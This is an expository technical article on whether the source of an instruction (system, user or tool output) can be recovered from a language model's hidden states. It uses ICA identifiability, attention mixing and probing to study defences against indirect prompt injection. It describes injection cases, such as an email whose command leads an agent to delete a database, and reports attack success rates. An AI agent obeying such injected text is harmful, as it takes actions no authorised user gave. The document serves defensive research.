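# When the source of an instruction can be recovered from mixed neural representations

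## What it means to recover the source of an instruction

A large language model takes in everything as one stretch of text, including the operator's rules, the user's request, any web pages or emails it has fetched and its own earlier reasoning. Recovering the source of an instruction means working out where it came from, using the numbers the model computes while processing that text. This matters most for agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as a mailbox or a database, because an agent may carry out a command that nobody with authority gave it.

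*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) starts with a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise an email that contains a request to delete a database. A sensible human assistant would mention the request in the summary and delete nothing. If the agent deletes the database, it has fallen for a prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source works as an instruction. The attack is indirect because the email's author needs no access to the agent and only has to write something that it will later process. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing messages designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants.

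*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, say, a web form. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the typed text as a command. Language models have no such guarantee, because they predict the next piece of text from all the text so far and nothing inside them enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

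The software that runs the agent has a record of where the email came from, because it fetched the email. But that record is outside the model, and the agent's next action comes from the model's internal states. If the source can be read from those states, a monitor might detect the email's command before the agent follows it, and training might teach the model to use the source information.

### From the email to a hidden state

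Before the model runs, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It also inserts role tags, which label each segment as system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool output. The user's request goes under the user tag and the email under the tool tag. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) says that the tags encode privilege, meaning that system prompts outrank user messages and the model should treat tool output as information rather than as commands.

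Role tags began as a formatting trick. According to *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), around 2020 people typed speaker labels into their prompts by hand so that a model would answer them instead of just continuing their text. ChatGPT turned the labels into tags that software inserts and users cannot alter. If someone types a tag into a commercial chat window, the provider neutralises it, for instance by passing it on as several ordinary tokens. Where this works, someone writing an email can include text that looks like a tag but cannot insert a real one.

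The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that a word has the same initial vector in a trusted instruction as in untrusted content. So "delete" in the email and "delete" in the user's message start with the same vector. In a conventional model, the token's identity enters only at this lookup, a design that *TIDE* (2026) proposes to change.

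A stack of layers now updates the vectors. Each layer adds its output to what is already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state, or activation. Some of the additions come from small networks that work on each token separately. The others come from attention, the step that moves information between tokens. An attention head (each layer has several) computes a "value" vector $v_j = W_V h_j$ from the hidden state $h_j$ of every token $j$ it can draw on. For token $i$ it then forms the weighted sum

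$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j,$$

where the weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one, and after a further matrix multiplication it adds the result to token $i$'s stream. The weights themselves depend on the hidden states, so each new text produces a different mixture.

In the models that run today's chatbots and agents, a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. The word "delete" in the email comes after the tool tag, so attention can carry information about the tag into the word's hidden state, which initially held no information about its source. The last token before the agent acts comes after both the user's request and the email, so it can draw on both. Suppose one attention head at that last token puts 0.7 of its weight on a token of the request and 0.3 on a token of the email. The head outputs $0.7\,v_{\text{request}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{email}}$, a single vector without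 a label showing which part came from which source. Pant and colleagues write the attention sum this way, as a trusted contribution plus an untrusted one.

Researchers train probes to find out what a hidden state contains. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one that computes $w \cdot h + b$, a weighted sum of the state's entries plus a constant, and converts the result into a probability. The researcher runs labeled texts through the model, saves the hidden states from one layer, and fits $w$ and $b$ to predict the labels without changing the model. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If two commands score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless sentences score 0.7 and 0.2, the command scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

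A probe learns whatever separates its training classes, which may not be what the researcher meant to measure. In ordinary chat logs, text under the user tag tends to look like a question or a request, so a probe could score well on phrasing alone. Ye and colleagues avoided this by wrapping the same neutral web text in each of five tags, so only the tag differed.

### Three meanings of "source"

"Source" can mean the channel an instruction came through, the authority it has in the task, or the role the model seems to assign to it. In the email case, each of these can indicate a different source.

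The channel an instruction arrives through is recorded. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives every message a role field that specifies its source, and the application sets this field, never the model. For the email's command, the field is set to "tool". This is provenance in the strict sense, though researchers divide it into different categories. Pant and colleagues use two, trusted for the developer's instructions and untrusted for anything a user or an attacker supplies. To fit the email case, their scheme would have to count the user as trusted.

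Instruction-or-data status is another matter. Say the user had written "do whatever the email asks". The email would arrive through the same tool, under the same tag and in the same words, and its command would now have the user's authority behind it. Or say the user pastes the email into the chat and asks for a summary. The command then stands under the user tag and is still only material to summarise. The *Model Spec* provides for both situations: tool output and quoted text have no authority by default, but an instruction in unquoted text can delegate some to them. (The main changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list for the August 2026 revision of the spec concern other things.)

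Yu and colleagues built prompts that separate status from channel. They pair an instruction to execute a request to add 24 and 76 with an instruction to summarise a note containing the same words. Each prompt comes with and without quotation marks around the sum. Both instructions are user messages, so a probe that tells them apart cannot be relying on the channel. Yu and colleagues call status "source role", whereas Ye and colleagues define a token's role by the tags around it.

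Status is also harder to label than channel, because no field in the software records it and users can delegate authority without saying so. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to build a feature normally wants it to follow the instruction files in the project folder, even though those files reach the model as tool output. OpenAI tells its models to use "context, common sense, and careful judgment" in such cases. If careful people would disagree about whether a command had authority, there is no correct label for a probe to recover.

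The perceived role is the role a probe decodes from the activations, regardless of the tag. If the email's author phrases the command as a user would, a probe may score it as user text even though it sits under the tool tag. Ye and colleagues found that writing style can outweigh the tag. A mismatch alone could mean that the probe is inaccurate, but they attribute it to the model because the probe's score also predicts which attacks succeed. They suggest that software could flag an injection by comparing the perceived role with the recorded one before the model answers.

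### Whose state the probe reads

A researcher can probe the hidden state of the word "delete" itself, or that of a later token that has drawn on the whole prompt. Ye and colleagues' role probes take the first approach. Yu and colleagues take the second, reading the "pre-action token", which is the last input token before the agent's next move. In chat formats, this token usually belongs to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. It is therefore the same whatever the email contains, so any information about the email in its hidden state must have arrived through attention.

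*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured how much of a token survives in its own hidden state in BERT, an early twelve-layer model. The researchers trained a linear map from hidden states back to the initial vectors, then picked the nearest token in the same sentence. At the last layer, this still found the right token 93% of the time. They also used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each hidden state. The token's own share had a median of 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. A token can evidently contribute only a small part of its own state and still be recognisable. The test was fairly easy, since the map had to choose among the tokens of one sentence (58 on average), and it identified tokens rather than their sources. BERT also lets tokens draw on later ones, which current chat models do not.

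The question of which channel a token came through has a single answer at the token's own position, but not at the pre-action token, where the state combines the system prompt, the user's request and the email. The sensible question there is whether the email's command has authority in the task. A probe that does well on one of these questions may fail on the other.

### Three recovery problems

Suppose first that we have a large collection of activations but no labels. This is blind recovery, and the relevant theory is the identifiability theory of independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for separating mixed signals. In that literature, "source" means an underlying signal, such as one voice in a recording of several, not a channel of text. No one appears to have proved an ICA theorem about the source of instructions in a language model, so applying the theory to the email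 is inference.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define the central term. A statistical model is a set of distributions $P_\theta$, one for each value of a parameter $\theta$. It is identifiable if the map from parameters to distributions is injective, meaning that different parameters never give the same distribution:

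$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2.$$

Their first example is a coin that lands heads with probability $\theta$. Enough tosses would reveal $\theta$, so the model is identifiable. Their second is a computer simulation of a coin. The program draws a number $z$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if $z$ is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so it is about 84% whether the mean and standard deviation are both 1 or both 2. More tosses or a better algorithm would not distinguish these cases, because identifiability is a property of the model, not of the estimation method.

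The tosses of the simulated coin still fix the ratio of $\mu$ to $\sigma$, so they determine both parameters up to a common scale factor. Parameters are known "up to an ambiguity" when, as here, the data narrow them down to a class of equivalents and no further. Fixing $\sigma$ at 1 in advance would remove the ambiguity, but we could not use the tosses to test that assumption. Whether an ambiguity does any harm depends on what one wants to know. Suppose a method sorted tokens perfectly into two groups without revealing which group was the user's. A few labelled examples would be enough to identify the user's group, but without them the method would be useless for security.

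Coins also show how the blind problem differs from the other two. Suppose someone has two coins in a pocket, picks one at random for each toss and reports only the result. If half the tosses land heads, the coins might have biases of 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.9 and 0.1, or both might be fair, so the biases are not identifiable. If the person also names the coin at each toss, both biases can soon be estimated to any precision. The remaining problem is labelled decoding, which here means guessing which coin produced a new toss when it isn't named. With biases of 0.6 and 0.4, the best possible guess is still wrong 40% of the time, even when both biases are known exactly, because the two distributions overlap. Pant and colleagues apply statistical decision theory to the same problem in provenance, tying the lowest achievable error to the distance between the trusted and untrusted distributions. Hidden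 states have hundreds or thousands of entries where a toss has one, so their distributions may overlap far less than the coins' do.

Training a probe is labelled decoding, and the software already has the labels for channels. Blind recovery, which uses no labels, is useful where labels are missing or disputed, as they often are when classifying text as instruction or data. Its theory also gives conditions under which the sources can be determined from their mixture.

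Finally, if an opponent swaps the second coin for one with the same bias as the first, every guess has even odds, however well the guesser had learned the old pair. When an adversary chooses the text, the problem calls for worst-case (minimax) analysis, which looks for the decoder that does best against the most damaging text an attacker could produce. The email's author has less freedom than the coin-swapper, because the message must still contain a command that works without a genuine user tag. How much protection that gives has to be measured, and the results on model behaviour are not encouraging. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human attackers, free to revise their attempts, succeeded nearly every time against leading models of late 2025 that scored almost perfectly on fixed benchmarks. They also cite tests from May 2026 in which a set of automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time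 against Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 25% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A probe's AUROC on a fixed test set has the same limitation as those benchmarks, because it averages over texts whose writers were not trying to fool the probe.

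## Recovering sources from linear mixtures

Blind recovery has its clearest theory when the mixing is linear. Picture two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone picks up a weighted sum of the voices, and the weights depend on where it stands. If $s = (s_1, s_2)$ holds the voices at one instant and $x = (x_1, x_2)$ holds the recordings, then

$$x = As,$$

where $A$ is a matrix of four unknown weights. Linear ICA tries to work out both $A$ and $s$ from many samples of $x$ and nothing else. It assumes that the sources are statistically independent, that there are as many recordings as sources, that $A$ is invertible, and that $A$ stays the same from one sample to the next. By convention every source has mean zero and variance one.

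### The Gaussian case

Independence alone is not enough. Suppose the sources are $n$ independent standard normal variables. Their joint density is $(2\pi)^{-n/2}\exp(-\tfrac12\|s\|^2)$, which depends only on the length of $s$. Now mix them with an orthogonal matrix $U$, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Since $s = U^\top x$, the density of the mixture is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{n/2}}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\|U^\top x\|^2\right)|\det U^\top| = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{n/2}}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\|x\|^2\right).$$

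The second equality holds because a rotation preserves length and has determinant 1 or −1. The resulting formula doesn't contain $U$, so every rotation produces the same distribution, and we couldn't determine which one did the mixing however much data we had.

The same thing happens when $A$ is not a rotation. A Gaussian mixture with mean zero depends only on its covariance matrix, $AA^\top$, and replacing $A$ by $AU$ leaves that matrix unchanged, because $AUU^\top A^\top = AA^\top$. With two sources, the covariance matrix has three distinct entries, but $A$ has four unknown ones. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the shortfall grows with the number of recordings, since $n$ recordings give roughly $n^2/2$ covariances for $n^2$ unknowns.

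### Two sources that ICA can separate

Let each source instead be +1 or −1 with even odds, and mix the two with a rotation:

$$x_1 = 0.8\,s_1 - 0.6\,s_2, \qquad x_2 = 0.6\,s_1 + 0.8\,s_2.$$

Four outcomes are possible, all equally likely.

| $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| −1 | 1 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |

Both recordings have mean zero and variance one, and they are uncorrelated, just as in the Gaussian mixture. But they are not independent, because whenever $x_1$ is 1.4, $x_2$ has to be −0.2. Gaussian sources would not produce this dependence, since Gaussian recordings that are uncorrelated are also independent.

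A theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s turns this clue into a guarantee. As stated in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024), the theorem concerns two weighted sums of the same independent, non-constant random variables. If the two sums are independent of each other, any variable with a non-zero weight in both must be Gaussian. Now suppose that no source is Gaussian and that an invertible linear transformation of $x$ gives outputs that are all independent. Then no source can appear in two outputs. Since there are as many outputs as sources and each output contains at least one source, each output is a single source times a constant.

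Comon proved in 1994 that, for an invertible $A$, the mixing is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. A single Gaussian source does not prevent identification because there is no other Gaussian source to rotate it with.

To find the transformation, ICA looks for directions in which the data look least Gaussian. The reason is the central limit theorem: roughly speaking, a sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than the variables that went into it, so a mixture gives itself away by being too bell-shaped. One measure of this is the kurtosis, which for a variable $y$ with mean zero and variance one is $E[y^4] - 3$. It is zero for a Gaussian and −2 for a source that is always +1 or −1. Any candidate direction in the example gives some $y = a s_1 + b s_2$ with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, and its kurtosis is

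$$-2(a^4 + b^4).$$

The kurtosis reaches −2 only when $a$ or $b$ is zero, which means $y$ is a pure source. An even mixture has a kurtosis of −1, and the recording $x_1$ has one of about −1.08. The combination $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$ reaches −2, and applying it to the four rows of the table gives 1, 1, −1, −1, which is exactly $s_1$. If the sources were Gaussian, the kurtosis would be zero in every direction, and the search could not tell a source from a mixture.

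If $A$ isn't a rotation, we first multiply the data by a matrix that makes the recordings uncorrelated, each with variance one. The remaining mixing is a rotation, so the search goes ahead as before.

### Components without names

The combination $-0.8x_1 - 0.6x_2$ also scores −2, and it gives $-s_1$. So does $-0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, which gives $s_2$. Nothing in the data makes one of these the first source or fixes its sign. The scale is just as arbitrary, because doubling a source and halving its column of $A$ leaves every recording as it was. In general, for any matrix $P$ that reorders the sources and any invertible diagonal matrix $D$ that rescales them,

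$$As = (APD)(D^{-1}P^\top s).$$

Setting every variance to one removes the scale but leaves the order and the signs.

The unknown order and signs of the recovered components are a minor problem for microphone recordings, since anyone can listen to the separated recordings and recognise the speakers, but they matter more for the source of an instruction. Even if hidden states contained one independent component for each of the five role tags, and ICA recovered all five perfectly, there would be 120 possible orders and 32 combinations of signs, or 3,840 ways to interpret the same result. We could identify the "user" component from a few tokens in the software's log, but we could not use the log to identify a component that tracked whether text was an instruction or data.

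The components ICA finds also may not include roles. ICA returns whatever varies independently, which in a language model might be the topic or the language of the text. Roles are poor candidates because they correlate with phrasing and content.

### More sources than measurements

If a third person speaks in the room but there are still only two microphones, the recordings might be $x_1 = s_1 + s_3$ and $x_2 = s_2 + s_3$. Statisticians call such a mixture overcomplete. Even knowing $A$ exactly is no longer enough to recover the sources, because $A$ has no inverse. We could add any number to both $s_1$ and $s_2$ and subtract it from $s_3$ without changing either recording.

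The data may still determine $A$. If no source is Gaussian, the only requirement is that no two columns of $A$ are parallel. Wang and Seigal settled the case of one Gaussian source. With $I$ measurements, almost every mixing matrix is identifiable if there are at most $I(I-1)/2$ sources, and almost none is if there are at least two more than that. This limit is six sources for four measurements, and about 8.4 million for the 4,096 entries of a hidden state in Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta.

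Extra knowledge about the sources can make some of them recoverable. If each of the three people could produce only +1 or −1, six of the eight joint outcomes would give a unique pair of recordings. The other two would both give $x = (0,0)$, so no method could tell them apart.

This case is relevant to hidden states because researchers often model a state as a sum of feature directions, with more directions than the state has entries but only a few active at a time. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that this "dictionary learning" is close to ICA, differing mainly in its larger number of components and the presence of noise. If one of the features were "this token came under the tool tag", its direction might be recoverable without labels under ICA's assumptions, but the method would not show what the direction represented. It would be harder to determine how strongly the feature was active in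 a particular token. This is an inference, and the independence assumption in particular looks doubtful for text.

### One attention layer

An attention head also computes a weighted sum, so we could treat the tokens as the voices and the attention weights as the mixing matrix. How hard it is to recover the sources then depends on what the observer can see.

Someone who runs the model can see the weights $A_{ij}$ and the value vectors $v_j$, and the software's log shows which positions are trusted ($T$) and which are not ($U$). The head's output for token $i$ then splits exactly:

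$$r_i = \sum_{j \in T} A_{ij} v_j + \sum_{j \in U} A_{ij} v_j.$$

This split only groups the terms of a sum into two sets and is not blind source separation. Pant and colleagues use it to argue that untrusted text always reaches the states that determine the model's actions. A model that gave such text no weight in those states would be useless because it could not respond to the text.

Individual terms of the sum can strongly affect what the model does. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) isolated the part of each attention update that came from one stretch of the prompt and deleted it as the model generated text. When that stretch contained a formatting rule, the output went from always following the rule to following it less than 5% of the time. This happened in all three models they tested, which had seven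 or eight billion parameters.

An observer who sees only $r_i$, and not the weights or value vectors, must recover $n$ vectors of dimension $d$ from $d$ numbers, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the text and $d$ is the dimension of the head. For 500 tokens and a head of dimension 128, that is 64,000 unknowns, plus the weights, from 128 numbers. For example, a head that puts 0.7 of its weight on the user's request and 0.3 on the email, with value vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), outputs (1.4, 0.6). Equal weights on (2.8, 0) and (0, 1.2) give the same output, and so does a single trusted token with the value (1.4, 0.6) and no email. More samples don't help the way they did with the microphones, because the weights change with every text.

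The difficulty comes from seeing one position without the weights. An observer who has the weights and one head's outputs at every position can undo the mixing. In a chat model the first token draws only on itself, so $r_1 = v_1$. If the second token puts 0.7 of its weight on the first and 0.3 on itself, then

$$v_2 = \frac{r_2 - 0.7\,r_1}{0.3}.$$

The same step works for each later token in turn, because every token's weight on itself is positive. When that weight is tiny, dividing by it magnifies any rounding error.

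Conversely, knowing the value vectors isn't always enough to recover the attention weights from a head's output. Brunner and colleagues proved that when the text is longer than the head's dimension by more than one token, different sets of weights can generally produce the same output. Suppose a head has one dimension and three tokens have values of 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 produce an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. If the middle token belongs to the email, we can't tell from the output whether that token received 90% or 10% of the attention.

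*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objected that the proof leaves out how a model generates its weights, which it computes from key vectors of limited size. The paper found that identifiability depends heavily on that size. The objection narrows the result, but inferring the email's influence from a head's output alone is still unsafe.

### Why the split fails in later layers

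At the first layer, the token vectors entering attention have not yet mixed, so sorting them by position also sorts them by origin. This stops being true at the second layer. Suppose the user sends a follow-up message after the agent has fetched the email, and a token of that message draws a fifth of its layer-one attention sum from the email. At layer two, the pre-action token gives half its weight to this user token. If we ignore everything except attention, about a tenth of what the pre-action token receives is then email content that arrived through a trusted position. The sum still splits exactly by position, but the part from trusted positions now includes some of the email.

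Chat models don't let a token draw on later ones, so contamination runs only forward. The system prompt and the original request come before the email, and their states contain nothing from it at any layer. The email's states do draw on the request, so the states labeled "untrusted" also contain trusted material.

Chen and colleagues compare two prompts that differ only in one span. For a token outside the span, the change in attention output has three parts. The direct part comes from the span's own tokens, and the indirect part comes from other tokens whose states have already changed. The third part, reweighting, comes from shifts in the attention weights over tokens whose states have not changed. For example, adding an email to the prompt can shrink the contribution of the user's request without changing the request's value vector, because the attention weights must sum to one.

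A split by token can be carried through the whole model, but only for one input at a time. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) does this for several open models by fixing an input and holding the attention weights and other nonlinear factors constant at their values for that input. The model's output vector then equals a sum of one matrix per token times that token's initial vector, with a relative error of about one in a million. We could sort those terms by channel too. But each matrix depends on the entire input and has to be recomputed for every new text. The matrix multiplying a word of the request may depend on the email, and treating the weights as constants hides that influence. ICA also has no fixed $A$ to estimate here, and the guarantees for linear ICA no longer apply when the mixing is nonlinear.

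Several papers have tried to measure how much mixing takes place. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) compared the length of the vector a token receives from its context within an attention block with the length of the part it keeps from itself, and found that the context's share was well below half. Brunner and colleagues measured how sensitive a token's state is to small changes in each input, and found that a token accounts for less than a third of its own state after one layer. Because the two methods measure different things, these results do not necessarily conflict.

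*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) also wrote the attention block as a sum with one transformed vector per token, and scored each token by how much its vector affected the result. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) set one token's value vector to zero and recorded how far the other tokens' states moved. Deleting the token would also have changed the query and key vectors that determine the attention weights, so the measurement would have combined two effects. These methods all need access to the model's internals, so they track each token's contribution rather than perform blind recovery.

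A token's identity stays fairly easy to read even after heavy mixing. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on recent models to identify tokens from the full vocabulary, which is harder than choosing among the tokens of one sentence. Accuracy was high in early layers, lowest around the middle of the network, and partly recovered before dropping again near the end. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) reports a similar dip in the vectors that models cache for each token to avoid recomputing them. A linear map followed by a nearest-neighbour search usually identified the right token 50% to 80% of the time, and at least 20% of the time at the worst layer.

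This is consistent with the count of unknowns above, because those decoders learned from labelled examples and chose from a finite vocabulary instead of recovering arbitrary vectors.

### Trying to unmix real hidden states

Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, tested blind separation on real hidden states, though for a different purpose. They want an untrusted graphics processor to do a language model's heavy arithmetic without revealing the user's prompt to whoever can read its memory. Trusted hardware stacks the hidden states of $n$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $H$, draws a secret random invertible matrix $A$, and sends out only

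$$U = AH.$$

The processor multiplies $U = AH$ by the model's weights $W$, and the trusted hardware then undoes the mixing, since $A^{-1}(AHW) = HW$. Each row of $U$ is a weighted sum of all the tokens' states. An eavesdropper therefore has to solve an ICA problem in which the tokens are the sources and the 4,096 entries of a Llama-2 state are the samples.

Without assumptions about $H$, the snoop could not recover it from $U$, because for any invertible $R$ the pair $AR^{-1}$ and $RH$ gives the same $U$. But real hidden states have structure. In a sample from the tenth layer of Llama-2 7B, almost all the vectors had nearly the same length (mean 24.2, standard deviation about 1), and by a standard estimate they varied in only about 123 effective dimensions out of 4,096.

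Rotations are convenient as secret matrices because they are easy to invert, but they leak:

$$U^\top U = H^\top A^\top A H = H^\top H.$$

As in the Gaussian proof, rotating the tokens leaves second-order statistics unchanged, so the snoop learns exactly how the entries of the hidden states vary together across the batch. That narrows the search to the 123 or so dimensions in use. The snoop also learns the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between tokens, but not the tokens themselves. To obscure this information, Belikov and Fedotov add "shield" rows $S$ of random numbers to the batch, which changes the visible matrix from $H^\top H$ to $H^\top H + S^\top S$. They also consider secret matrices that are not rotations, which hide $H^\top H$ but take more computation to invert.

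They scored ICA by the cosine similarity between each recovered vector and its true match, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. With weak shields or none, the median was between 0.42 and 0.53. With weak shields and at least 256 rows, the top 5% of recoveries reached about 0.97 or more. This figure fell below 0.28 when shield rows made up 5% of the batch and were ten times as long as a typical state.

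Belikov and Fedotov also gave the attacker some of the true states to start from. This helped only when more than 90% of the rows were known, and with fewer, recovery of the rest usually got worse. The exact numbers should be treated with some caution, because the 95th percentile in this test was only 0.34 with no rows known, far below the 0.97 in the other experiment. Combining ten batches didn't help, because each batch had a new secret matrix. If the matrix had stayed fixed and the sources had met ICA's conditions, the attacker could have estimated the matrix up to order and scale.

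A neural network attacker does not depend on ICA's assumptions. Belikov and Fedotov trained a transformer with 60 million parameters to recover the original states from $U$, and measured how much probability it assigned to the correct ones. Chance was about 0.065. Without shields, the results depended strongly on how many texts were mixed.

| Texts in the mixture | Tokens from each text | Score on held-out data |
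|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.44 |
| 4–8 | 32–64 | 0.22 |
| 8–16 | 16–32 | 0.15 |
| 16–32 | 8–16 | 0.11 |
| 32–64 | 4–8 | 0.07 |

(The attacker saw every row of $U$ in the four-text run and 96% of the rows in the others.) Belikov and Fedotov's explanation is that tokens from the same text share context and so vary together, which a trained network can exploit. ICA assumes its sources have no such dependence.

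An easier task was to identify which texts had contributed to the mixture, where chance was 0.0625. Under weak shielding, the network scored 0.82 on Llama-2 states. The most effective shields cut this to 0.07, but with the same shields the score was still 0.54 on states from a Qwen-family model, and no setting brought Qwen below 0.26. So a mixture can hide individual tokens fairly well and still reveal which documents they came from. This is the more interesting result for provenance, although recognising a document doesn't establish whether it came from the user or from a tool.

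GELO's mixing is harder to undo than attention's in two respects. Its matrix is random, secret and unrelated to the text, whereas a model computes its attention weights from the hidden states by fixed rules, and anyone running the model can read them. GELO also replaces each token's state with a mixture of the whole batch, while attention adds a mixture to the token's existing state and leaves the token in its own position, where the software's log can label it. GELO's mixing is easier to undo in another respect, because an attacker sees as many mixtures as there are tokens, while a probe at the pre-action token gets a single vector. But the probe reads $H$ directly and has labels to learn from, so it doesn't need to find a secret matrix, and the failure of these attacks doesn't limit how well it can do.

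## Why nonlinear mixtures cannot be separated blindly

Linear ICA works because only the right unmixing makes the outputs independent, as long as at most one source is Gaussian. This is no longer true when the mixing can be nonlinear. Let the recordings be $x = f(s)$, where the sources $s$ are independent and all we know about $f$ is that it is smooth and invertible. There are always infinitely many functions $g$ that make the entries of $g(x)$ independent, and their outputs may still mix the sources. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) proves this and shows how to construct families of false solutions.

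### Making an independent partner for any variable

Take any two recordings with a joint density and define

$$z = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

The variable $z$ is the fraction of cases with the same $x_1$ in which the second recording is no higher than in the present case. Among those cases, $z$ is uniform between 0 and 1, because a tenth of them lie in the lowest tenth, and so on. This holds for every value of $x_1$, so $z$ is independent of $x_1$.

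Suppose the recordings are Gaussian with mean zero, variance one and correlation 0.8. Given $x_1$, the second recording is normal with mean $0.8x_1$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-0.64} = 0.6$, so

$$z = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x_2 - 0.8\,x_1}{0.6}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. At the point (1, 1) this is $\Phi(0.33)$, or about 0.63. We could now present $x_1$ and $z$ as the two sources. But we could equally have started from $x_2$ and built a partner for that, which also equals 0.63 at (1, 1). Independence alone would let either raw recording pass as a source.

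Gaussian sources were already hopeless in the linear case, so here is an example that linear ICA can solve. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the recordings be their sum and their difference. When the sum is at most 1, the construction gives

$$z = \frac{s_1}{s_1 + s_2},$$

and a similar formula covers larger sums. So the data split into a total and a share, which are independent of each other although both depend on both sources. If the sources are 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 0.5 and the share is 0.6. We can also stretch the total until it is uniform, which turns 0.5 into 0.125. The false pair (0.125, 0.6) then stands in for the true pair (0.3, 0.2), and over many samples the false pairs fill the unit square just as evenly as the true ones. No test of the outputs' distribution could expose the swap.

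Hyvärinen and colleagues trace this construction to Darmois in 1952 and describe the 1999 version as a slight generalisation. They add that we can start with any transformation $h(x_1, x_2)$ instead of a raw recording and build its partner, so the choice of "source" is almost unlimited. With more recordings, we repeat the step, conditioning the third recording on the first two, and so on. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, note that the outputs are independent even if the original sources were not. Independent components in the hidden states of a language model, where role and phrasing go together, would therefore not be evidence that the model had built those states from independent parts.

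### Rotating by an angle that depends on the radius

Another way to produce false solutions is to scramble the sources themselves. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent standard Gaussians, and write each point in polar coordinates, with radius $r$ and angle $\varphi$. Now rotate each point by an angle that depends on its radius:

$$(r, \varphi) \mapsto (r, \varphi + \alpha(r)).$$

The map keeps every point on its own circle, where the Gaussian density is constant, and it preserves area, so the new coordinates are also independent standard Gaussians.

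Suppose the rotation is a quarter turn per unit of radius. Then (1, 0) goes to (0, 1), (2, 0) goes to (−2, 0), and (3, 0) goes to (0, −3). The second source was zero at all three points, but after the scrambling, changing the first source alone changes both coordinates. If $m$ is the scrambling, then $f \circ m^{-1}$ applied to the scrambled sources produces the same recordings as $f$ applied to the true ones.

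Non-Gaussian sources don't make nonlinear mixtures blindly separable. Gresele and colleagues describe a scrambling that converts each source to a Gaussian, rotates the result and converts back. For example, if two uniform sources have values of 0.84 and 0.50, their Gaussian values are about 1 and 0. Rotating by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.71, and converting back gives 0.76 and 0.76. The new variables are again independent and uniform.

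Knowing part of the mixing function $f$ doesn't help much either. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) states the radius-dependent rotation for sources distributed uniformly over a cube. The rotation angle falls to zero before the cube's walls, so someone who knew $f$ everywhere near the boundary still couldn't rule out that the sources were scrambled in the interior.

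### The impossibility theorem and 12,000 models

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem under the name of disentanglement, the attempt to learn representations in which each coordinate follows one underlying factor, such as the position or colour of an object in a picture. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general impossibility theorem. Let $z$ have at least two coordinates and a density that factorises, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ from the support of $z$ to itself such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and

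$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

The second condition means that every new coordinate depends on every old one. Suppose a method finds a representation that separates the factors $z$ perfectly. The same data could have come from the factors $f(z)$, which that representation entangles completely. The method uses only the data, so it cannot distinguish between the two cases.

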